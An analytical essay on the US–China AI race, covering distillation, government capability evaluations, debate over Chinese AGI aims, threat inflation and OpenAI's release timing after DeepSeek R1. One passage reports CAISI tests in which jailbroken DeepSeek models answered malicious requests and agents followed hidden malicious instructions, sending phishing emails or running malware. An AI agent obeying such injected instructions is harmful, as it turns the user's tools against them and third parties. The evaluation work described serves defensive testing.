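Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. The example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

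A model that learned to program by training on Claude's answers, a method called distillation, can still program, so its test scores are genuine. But the scores can be a misleading guide to whether China could take the lead, because distillation helps a developer catch up with a better model and helps much less once there is no better model to copy. If distillation explains most of China's progress, a secret Chinese breakthrough far beyond American models is less likely than the narrow gap between public models suggests.

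Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The official gave no figures, and both sides have an interest in the answer, since Washington uses its view to justify restrictions and the other explanation protects the Chinese companies' reputations.

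### What official bodies conclude

CAISI has the clearest official assignment to measure Chinese AI. Its parent standards agency, NIST, describes its job as assessing the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems and the state of international competition. CAISI publishes 95% error ranges and hedges some claims, writing that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rates GLM-5.2's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

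Using its own tasks, UK AISI found in July that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, close to CAISI's figure. This makes it less likely that CAISI overstates the American lead, which a reader might suspect because NIST describes CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. However, both institutes measure models that companies have published, and neither estimates the probability that China has something better in secret.

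That question falls to intelligence agencies. The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026. Clayton's position would give the force access to secret evidence about foreign AI, but his leadership does not establish that its work includes assessing foreign programs.

### Alarm or complacency?

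The reaction to Kimi K3 supports the view that the alarm went beyond the evidence. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared one day after the release, before any government had tested the model. Within a week, the British and American institutes had found it far behind in hacking, and within two months it had fallen from third to ninth on the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that K3 answered more factual questions correctly than Moonshot's previous model but had a higher rate of made-up answers, 51% compared with 39%.

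There is also good evidence that Americans underestimated China. Chow recalls that in late 2022 some experts put the United States three years or more ahead. In the first half of 2026, according to Axios, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. Most measurements then showed the gap shrinking. UK AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months, and CAISI's overall figure fell from about eight months for V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2. In Epoch's comparison, however, the average delay for open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

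Repeated tests by several groups suggest that, over the years up to mid-2026, people more often underestimated Chinese AI than overreacted to it. The evidence of alarm is stronger in particular weeks, when commentators treated a few good scores as proof that the gap had closed. The longer record fits poorly with the claim that leaders assume the worst about rivals, because many American leaders chose a reassuring estimate from the range available.

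The gap may widen next. On November 19, 2026, the US began restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centers. American companies have also become better at blocking distillation. According to the Business Times, Z.AI's next flagship is late partly for that reason, and Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. These accounts come from anonymous sources, some of whom may want the restrictions to look either effective or harmful.

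If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, CAISI and Epoch should be able to detect it within a few releases, but they will have more trouble finding the cause. The chip rule and the better defenses against copying arrived at almost the same time, so a wider gap would fit both the American official's explanation of China's progress and that of people close to the Chinese developers.

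## Evidence on what China and the United States are trying to build

Test scores are evidence of what Chinese companies can build, but not of whether China's government wants AGI or how much it would give up to get it first. Suppose analysts think China would have a 30% chance of reaching AGI during a six-month delay if it were running a crash program, and a 2% chance otherwise. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a program, the overall chance is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%.

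That is far below the 20% threshold in the first example of the break-even rule, so these analysts would advise waiting. They would have to be about 64% sure that the program exists before rushing was the better choice. A worst-case planner assumes that it exists and rushes, because the 30% figure is above the threshold.

### What plans, speeches and budgets can show

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
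|---|---|---|
| Government plans | What ministries and provinces have orders to promote | Officials would leave a secret program out |
| Leaders' speeches | Which subjects leaders consider important | Readers can find almost any ambition in general words |
| Budgets and investment | What people are paying for | A shortage of chips holds spending down whatever the aim |
| Company statements | What founders want, or want investors and recruits to hear | They don't commit the state |

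DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a discussion among specialists, describes the new five-year plan as a signal of China's technological targets and the tools it will use to reach them. Such plans are good evidence of ordinary policy because local officials have to read them to know what to do, but they do little to rule out a hidden program.

American sources are just as mixed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets "global dominance" as its goal, but Transformer quotes a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissing the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. The administration talks more about getting the world to use American technology, but leading American companies say openly that they are building AGI. Someone in Beijing who read only the companies' statements would get a very different idea of American aims from someone who read only the government's, and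 the same is true of an American reading about China.

### The case that China is mainly spreading AI

China's main national AI policy is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025. The initiative sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the initiative. The five-year plan of March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this wording is cautious compared with the firm targets elsewhere in the plan.

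Chinese scientists disagree about whether larger language models will lead to AGI. According to American Affairs, the most influential view in practice is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials intent on getting AI widely used within China, in ways they can monitor and steer.

The spending figures support the same conclusion. Luong cites Bloomberg estimates that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. A Bank of America estimate for China was higher, at up to $98 billion. On these estimates, the American total was roughly 3.6 to nine times the Chinese one.

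Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry care more about efficient models, adoption and robots than about AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to both limits on the industry and government priorities. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that the two countries are pursuing different goals. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that there is no sign of a Manhattan Project-style investment in it.

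These writers are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind much of Transformer's article, which also quotes Chan. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. But *Sharper* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, also describes the two countries' strategies as dramatically different.

The best reply is that China may have adopted its approach because it lacks chips, rather than by preference. Luong calls this an open question. If a lack of chips is the reason, China's aim could change when its supply does. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study, estimates that in 2027 the United States will have seven times as much computing capacity as Chinese firms can use. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies, that ratio could fall to between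 three and five by 2030.

China's response to Nvidia's H200 chip is decent evidence that the country is not rushing to build AGI, but weak evidence that it is not trying to build it at all. After Washington allowed sales of the chip to China, the Chinese government made its companies seek approval to buy it, and Graylin reports that apparently none had been sold by spring 2026. A government in a desperate hurry for AGI would surely have wanted those chips. Rhodium Group explains the refusal as a way to force the growth of a domestic chip industry, and a government that wanted AGI eventually might do the same.

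### The case that China wants AGI too

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) have all said they are pursuing AGI. Some Chinese developers now talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

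Stated ambitions are weak evidence of what a company intends to do, and Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion by spring 2026, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But a small budget doesn't show that an ambition is insincere, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have built strong models with far less computing power than their American rivals.

It is harder to show that the state shares the companies' goal. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* cites a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping called AI a strategic resource for "leapfrog development". It argues that the speech presupposed AGI ambitions, although Xi never used the term. This inference is weak, because a leader who saw AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity could have given the same speech.

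*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents state support for embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, drones and other machines, and finds that China is pursuing it both for profit and as a path to AGI. Several prominent Chinese scientists believe that AGI has to learn by acting in the physical world. The factories full of robots that Graylin and Chan cite as evidence of a different goal could therefore be part of the AGI effort. An American who looked only for large language models would miss this part of it, much as Western analysts missed Iraq's use of electromagnets to enrich uranium.

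State subsidies are weaker evidence of what China is trying to build. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, but cheap power helps a data center whether it is training an AGI or running a factory's scheduling software. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that Chinese companies publish their models as part of a state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on them. Even if that is right, the strategy is a bid for customers and influence.

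Graylin disputes that Chinese companies publish their models as part of a state strategy. He writes that Alibaba did so to sell cloud services and DeepSeek to attract researchers. He concedes that the state can redirect these companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, and that American policymakers may have seen intelligence that the public has not.

Official Chinese statements on AI began to change in late 2026. On November 16, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view. Still, it makes it harder to argue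 that Chinese officials don't think in these terms. An official who believes an intelligence explosion is possible has reason both to fear it and to want control of it.

The evidence best fits a Chinese government that is spreading AI through the economy and subsidizing companies that want AGI, but has not begun its own crash program to build it. One sign of such a program would be the state taking control of the country's scarce chips and concentrating them in one place. Transformer considers this necessary for a serious state-led effort and found no concerted move toward it by spring 2026.

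### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give their supplies top priority. The commission held six public hearings with 59 witnesses, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report.

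USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, gives plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI, including Xi's bet on high technology, Chinese military uses of AI, and earlier national programs such as the one that produced China's atomic bomb in 1964. But it also finds that China was having "mixed success" in AI and that the United States led in models, computing power and advanced chips. The commissioners recommended that the United States move quickly even though they believed it was already ahead.

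One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for support for this claim. He writes in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States pursue it.

Lovely also revisited China's 2017 AI plan, which Americans often cite because it aims for world leadership by 2030. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry, which Lovely puts at about $190 billion. He cites a commercial forecast that China's AI market would reach $155 billion by then anyway, and the American market $224 billion. He reads the plan as an ordinary bid for industrial growth.

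He also noticed technical mistakes. The report calls OpenAI a "closed model", although it is a company, and defines AGI both as AI that is as good as people and as AI that surpasses the best of them. These mistakes suggest that the commissioners lacked technical help, but have little bearing on what China intends.

The commission has two possible defenses. First, it received classified briefings and could put what it learned in a classified annex. The examples it lists include Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese surveillance satellites, but not AI, although the list is incomplete. Second, its case doesn't strictly require China to be racing. If the first country to get AGI gains a lasting advantage, the United States might want to be first even if China is moving slowly.

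In a reply to Lovely, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, supported his criticism and disputed this second defense. Gwern relayed an account by Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science. After meeting investors, researchers and officials in China, Hsu reported that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in one. The people he met expected to catch up a few years after any American breakthrough and make more money from it. This is one traveler's account from 2024, but it deserves some weight because it went against what Hsu had been saying for years.

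Gwern then asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two. Once the United States revealed an AGI, China would know that AGI was possible and start its own crash program. The American government would then have to attack that program, bargain with China, or lose its lead. The original Manhattan Project continued after it was clear that Germany had no comparable program, and its bomb gave the Soviet Union a reason to build one. Planners who consider only the danger of coming second overlook these problems.

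The commission later turned to other topics. Its 2025 report called for a large initiative to stay ahead in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The technology chapters of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover China's use of data and its efforts to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. Between the two reports, Luong's staff paper described China as having a fundamentally different theory of how a country comes to lead in AI, through wide adoption rather than a single breakthrough model. That is hard to reconcile with Helberg's claim, although a staff paper isn't a statement of the commissioners' views.

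On the public evidence, Helberg's statement was threat inflation. He stated as fact that China was racing, whereas a worst-case assessment would have been that nobody could rule it out.

### Whether Americans see their own goal in China

If Americans are mirror-imaging, we would expect them to attribute the AGI goal to China without evidence from China, and to assume China will pursue it as the United States does. The 2024 recommendation and the common reading of the 2017 plan both fit the first of these predictions.

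The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can be translated as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Luong explains that Chinese documents use it for AI with broad abilities, without measuring it against human intelligence, and tie it to goals such as more productive factories. An American who sees "AGI" in a translated plan may therefore misunderstand what its drafters meant.

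However, this can't explain everyone who thinks China wants AGI. Luong takes the point about translation from an earlier report by William Hannas and others. Hannas, who is also lead author on the study of embodied AI, knows the difference between the terms. He still concludes that China is seeking AGI, but by a route most American companies are not taking, which is close to the opposite of mirror-imaging.

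American officials may also be copying one another's views more than projecting their own onto China. Transformer reports that many officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI was near and that the first country to reach it would dominate. Several had worked at the same few research groups. Someone who holds those beliefs will see little need to check whether China's leaders share them, because the value of reaching AGI first seems obvious.

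### How Chinese analysts read the United States

Chinese military researchers also worry about the worst case. They fear that American AI could help locate and strike China's nuclear forces, according to a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies that Stanciuc (2026) summarizes in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. Military researchers everywhere have the job of imagining such dangers, so the studies don't prove that Xi shares the fear. Even if he does, China might not deploy AI hastily in response, since it could hide its missiles better or build more of them.

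In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao of Tsinghua University warns that talk of a race deepens mistrust and so worsens the security dilemma. Such talk also makes an accident harder to recognize, because a government that expects an attack may mistake a malfunction for one. In a small example of the damage, reported by Transformer, a Chinese participant at a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the Action Plan's opening line about racing for dominance made it harder to argue for safety rules inside China.

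Chinese readers also discount what they hear from Washington. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), accuses the USCC of hyping China's advantages in data. It quotes Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, who explains that Beijing sees the commission as a policy actor and not a neutral fact-finder. Commissioners visited China in July 2026 for the first time in seven years, and they failed to get many of the meetings they wanted. Exaggeration thus reduced access for the people who most needed to learn about Chinese aims.

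Other Chinese observers recognize that Americans disagree about AGI strategy. Fudan University's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), a commentary on a RAND report, describes a global debate between people who want rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat. Observers who read RAND's work are less likely to mistake one commission's proposal for settled national policy.

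In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue about AI, set up a channel for reporting incidents, and call AI "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Analysts will need to read that phrase carefully in official statements, where it may mean nothing more than AI.

### Who used the China argument, and for what

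Many American companies and investors have warned about China while asking for something. The examples below come mostly from Transformer.

| Who | The warning or argument | What they wanted | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (2018) | Limits on facial recognition would put America behind China | Lighter rules | Fewer limits on Meta's products |
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China was outspending America on AI three to one | A larger Pentagon AI budget | Defense contracts, including one for $249 million in 2022 |
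| Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) | The free world's survival was at stake | A trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power | Returns for his later hedge fund, which invests in both |
| A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz (2024) | A California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill | Fewer duties for AI companies |
| OpenAI (2025) | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Faster data center construction and looser copyright rules | Cheaper growth |
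| Anthropic | China could overtake America if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |

The California bill is the most relevant to hasty deployment because it would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. In Washington, lobbyists made a similar argument for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) suspect that the race gives some companies an excuse for neglecting safety. They also quote politicians of both parties, including Vice President Vance, who worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk of AI.

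People who stand to gain from a warning may still believe it. A private message doubting a threat that the sender was describing in public would prove insincerity, but none has surfaced. The closest evidence is Altman's 2017 claim of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", for which he gave officials no source.

There is weaker evidence of opportunism. Two years before his warning, Zuckerberg was jogging around Tiananmen Square to win favor with the Chinese government. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, from data centers to copyright. Since the argument supported everything OpenAI already wanted, it probably wasn't the reason OpenAI wanted those things. Politicians also reward companies for invoking China. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word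 China to anything and you can get it done".

Other evidence suggests that Aschenbrenner and Helberg were sincere. Aschenbrenner started his fund after publishing his warning, and someone who believed that warning would buy shares in power and chip companies, as he did. Helberg was advising the chief executive of Palantir, a defense contractor, when he called for a government AGI program. He also suggested easier permits for data centers, according to a report carried by ThePrint. But his job can't explain why 11 other commissioners approved the report calling for that program.

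A better test is whether people would give something up for the position they argue for. Anthropic and its allies want to give up sales to China and, according to Rhodium Group, to develop AI somewhat more slowly themselves. They believe that fully automated AI research could be dangerous enough to justify limits on how fast companies develop it, and that the United States can accept such limits only if tighter chip controls also slow China down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes money by selling chips, plays down the danger and argues that selling them to China keeps it dependent on American technology.

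Anthropic uses fear of China to argue for slowing down, on the condition that China has to slow down too, which suggests that such fear doesn't always lead to haste. But if the chip controls fail, the same argument becomes a reason to keep going at full speed.

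## What happened after DeepSeek's releases in 2025

Liang Wenfeng, the head of the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023. In January 2025 the company's R1 model startled American investors and politicians, and within a week the head of OpenAI promised to bring some releases forward. The records from that year are good enough to check each step from a rival's progress to hasty deployment.

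| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3, a general language model, and reports a training cost of under $6 million |
| January 17, 2025 | Sam Altman says OpenAI will launch its o3-mini model in a couple of weeks |
| January 20 | DeepSeek publishes R1, which reasons step by step before answering |
| January 27 | Nvidia's shares fall 17%, and Altman promises to "pull up some releases" |
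| January 31 | OpenAI releases o3-mini |
| February 2 | OpenAI releases deep research, a research agent, to its highest-paying subscribers |
| February 25 | OpenAI gives more subscribers deep research and publishes its safety report |
| April | A House committee reports on DeepSeek, and Washington halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| May | DeepSeek updates R1 (R1-0528) |
| August | OpenAI releases open-weight models, DeepSeek releases V3.1, and Washington lets H20 sales resume |
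| September 30 | The US government publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek's models |
| December | DeepSeek releases V3.2 |

### A model anyone could download

Secrecy, the first link in the chain, was mostly missing. DeepSeek published the trained parameters of both V3 and R1, along with papers describing how it had built them. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a late January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains how the two models differ. V3 learned mainly from huge amounts of text. R1 added a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for reasoning its way to correct answers. OpenAI had done the same with its o1 model in September 2024, and R1 performed about as well as o1.

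The surprise came largely from inattention to published work. Amodei considered V3 the real innovation, because DeepSeek's engineers had found ways to train and run a large model with less computing power, and he wrote that Anthropic had noticed it a month before the panic. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) said that many people in the field already knew Chinese startups had caught up. The public noticed only when DeepSeek's free app reached the top of Apple's download chart. Amodei suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because users could see its reasoning, unlike o1's.

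Investors did not react to R1 as if they expected an arms race. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal*, Nvidia lost about $600 billion in value on January 27. Investors who expected the United States to start a crash program would have bought Nvidia shares. Five large American technology companies were planning to spend some $310 billion that year, including on AI data centers and chips, and R1 made investors wonder whether the companies needed to spend that much. Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's value baffling, because companies usually respond to cheaper training by training better models for the same money.

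DeepSeek released much stronger models later in the year without causing another sell-off on that scale. By then, investors were used to the idea that a Chinese company could build good models cheaply.

### Cost, chips and copying

Publishing a model doesn't reveal everything about how a company made it. Amodei points out that outsiders could verify V3's size but not how much text DeepSeek had trained it on. The main disputes were about three things that outsiders could not determine from the published files.

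DeepSeek's V3 paper reported that training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.58 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that Bank of America called the figure misleading because it left out research, experiments and data. But the paper had stated that the figure covered only the final training run. The confusion arose when commentators compared the cost of that one run with the entire budgets of American companies.

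Amodei made a fairer comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was trained 9 to 12 months earlier and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was worse than the best American models by a further factor of two. On those assumptions, if an American model had cost $40 million a year earlier, V3 should have cost about $5 million (40 ÷ 4 ÷ 2), which is close to what DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's engineering was impressive, but its costs were roughly in line with the existing trend.

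Amodei runs a competitor, and both the fourfold decline and the factor of two are his own estimates. Later evidence supports his related guess that turning V3 into R1 was very cheap. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of that stage at $294,000.

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which Amodei valued at roughly $1 billion. Both figures could be right, because training V3 would have left most of the fleet free for experiments and other models. All 50,000 chips, working at the speed of an H800, would have finished the training in a little over two days.

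Amodei had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and he corrected this in his essay. SemiAnalysis had described a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. The United States had never allowed sales of the H100 to China, so Amodei's earlier claim implied smuggling on a huge scale. Sales of the H800 had been legal until October 2023 and sales of the H20 still were, so the mixture SemiAnalysis described implied that DeepSeek had bought many of its chips legally. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied with the export rules. No public count has settled how many chips DeepSeek had or how many were smuggled.

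**Copying from OpenAI.** In late January, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek's researchers later denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained some text written by other companies' models. Outsiders would need OpenAI's usage records to check whether DeepSeek had also collected answers deliberately. If DeepSeek had relied heavily on those answers, R1 was poor evidence that the company could overtake OpenAI.

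These disputes support the second link, uncertainty, but they concerned how DeepSeek had built its model. Anyone could measure what the model did.

### First impressions and the September evaluation

CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results from 19 benchmarks. The table compares these results with what people believed in January.

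| Belief in January | Finding in September | Was the belief wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 is about as good as o1 | The best American model beats V3.1 on almost every benchmark | The evaluation can't tell, because CAISI did not test o1 |
| DeepSeek's models are much cheaper to use | One American model costs 35% less for similar performance | Not necessarily, because the American model is newer |
| People around the world will adopt R1 | Downloads of DeepSeek's models are up nearly 1,000% since January | No |

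Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper American model as GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released in August. This finding fits Amodei's January prediction that American companies would soon match DeepSeek's cost reductions.

GPT-5 and V3.1 both came out in August, so comparing them is the fairest measure of the performance gap. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 solved 40% of the tasks on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, against 74% for the best American model. The gap was much smaller on graduate-level science questions, at 79% and 87%, according to scores that NIST published later. DeepSeek was also improving quickly. In the same NIST scores, R1 fixed 25% of the software faults in SWE-Bench Verified, while V3.1 fixed 55% and GPT-5 63%.

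Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that American AI "dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That fairly describes the hacking results but not the science results, and CAISI described its findings as preliminary, according to MeriTalk. January's alarm and September's celebration were both stronger than the tests justified. CAISI's 2026 evaluation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, although NIST reports that V4 was cheaper to use than similar American models.

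The evaluation also found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's safeguards. When testers used a common trick to get around the models' rules, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on, and agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware.

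DeepSeek's weak safeguards fit race models, which predict that a developer that is behind will cut safety because it has the most to gain from doing so. But DeepSeek may instead have cared little about safeguards or lacked the staff to build them. Showing that it hurried would require evidence that it dropped work it had planned. CAISI also tested downloaded copies of the models, so the results may not apply to DeepSeek's own app, which can have additional filters.

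### How American leaders read R1

President Trump called R1 "a wakeup call for our industries" but also "a positive development", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that China was trying to gain an advantage over the United States in AI. In these remarks, neither man claimed that China secretly had something better.

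Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, told journalists on a call that R1 showed why the United States had to win the AI race, but he also estimated that DeepSeek was some months behind OpenAI. A worst-case assessment would have started from the possibility that DeepSeek had caught up or was hiding a stronger model.

Altman's public reaction was similar. In the post reproduced in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025), he called R1 impressive for its price and welcomed the competition. He wrote that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models" and that "we will pull up some releases", though the company would mostly continue with its existing research plans. Taken at face value, the post shows confidence in OpenAI's lead and a willingness to hurry anyway. But public posts are written for customers and investors, so it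 may not reveal what OpenAI's leaders feared privately.

### Which releases moved

Altman did not name the releases he had in mind. The table compares OpenAI's public plans with what it did.

| Product | Public plan before R1 | What happened | Effect of Chinese competition on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Around the end of January | Released January 31 | Disputed, but probably small |
| Deep research | No date announced | Released to some subscribers on February 2 | Unknown |
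| Full o3 | Shortly after o3-mini | Cancelled as a separate product in February, then released in April | No sign that it came sooner |
| Open-weight models | None announced | Released in August after two delays | Helped prompt the release, but safety tests delayed it |

The usual example of haste is OpenAI's release of o3-mini. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI moved up the release date in response to DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI denied this and said it had kept to its original schedule, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI.

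The earlier record favors OpenAI. When OpenAI previewed o3-mini in December 2024, Altman said it would launch around the end of January, Quartz reported. On January 17, three days before R1 came out, he said that OpenAI had finalized a version and would release it in a couple of weeks, according to Babu (2025), in *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon*. OpenAI released it on January 31, exactly two weeks after that statement.

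Wired's sources could still be right. OpenAI might have privately decided to delay the model and then changed its mind, or it might have moved the launch by a few days within the same window. Its internal schedule from before January 20 would show whether either happened. Judging by the public dates alone, R1 probably had little effect on the timing.

Soon after DeepSeek's success, OpenAI scrapped plans to launch the full o3, its strongest model, as a separate product. Futurism thought the timing was significant and speculated that o3 might have disappointed people. Whatever the reason, the decision is evidence against a general rush. But OpenAI did build deep research on an early version of o3, so some customers could use the model in a limited form in February.

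OpenAI's open-weight models show the clearest influence from China. On January 31, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports. In August he told reporters, including one from Fortune (2025), that without OpenAI's models the world would have been built mostly on Chinese open-source ones, and that this was one factor in the decision to release them.

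Yet OpenAI postponed the release twice. Announcing the second delay in July, Altman, its chief executive, said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and did not know how long this would take, according to Phillips of the South China Morning Post. OpenAI had a strong reason to be careful because it could not recall open weights. Outsiders can't verify that safety was the only cause of the delay. Still, in the case where Altman openly credited Chinese competition, OpenAI reported adding tests rather than dropping them.

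### What happened to safety work

When OpenAI released o3-mini, it published a system card, its usual report on a model's risks and safety tests. According to the card, outside testers had examined a nearly final version of the model. OpenAI also reused the results of two studies of how well that version could persuade people, and ran the other evaluations on the version it released. The two versions shared a base model and differed only by small improvements in later training. Reusing the results saved time, but it could be sensible even without time pressure.

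Deep research is a more likely example of a shortcut. The tool searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. OpenAI released it on February 2 without a system card. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *We’re in Deep Research* (2025) that OpenAI had published a card showing that o3-mini was safe to release, then two days later released something much more capable without one. He thought this went against the spirit of AI companies' commitments to governments about publishing safety information. He had the impression that OpenAI had rushed the product out because of R1, but stressed that nobody had confirmed it.

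Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, was also disappointed. OpenAI's announcement promised "even more rigorous testing" in the following weeks, and he asked whether this meant the company had run automated tests but human testers had not yet tried to break the system.

On February 3, OpenAI added a reply to its *Introducing deep research* (2025). The company said it had tested the underlying version of o3, rated the model's risk as medium and completed its governance reviews. OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy models rated medium or below. It said it had also tested the new risks of letting the model browse the web, and it promised a system card when it gave more subscribers access.

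OpenAI told Mowshowitz that it considered safety testing necessary before any release, but thought it had to publish the results only when a model became available on its cheaper plans or to outside software developers. Mowshowitz thought this threshold was wrong, since anyone could already get access for $200 a month.

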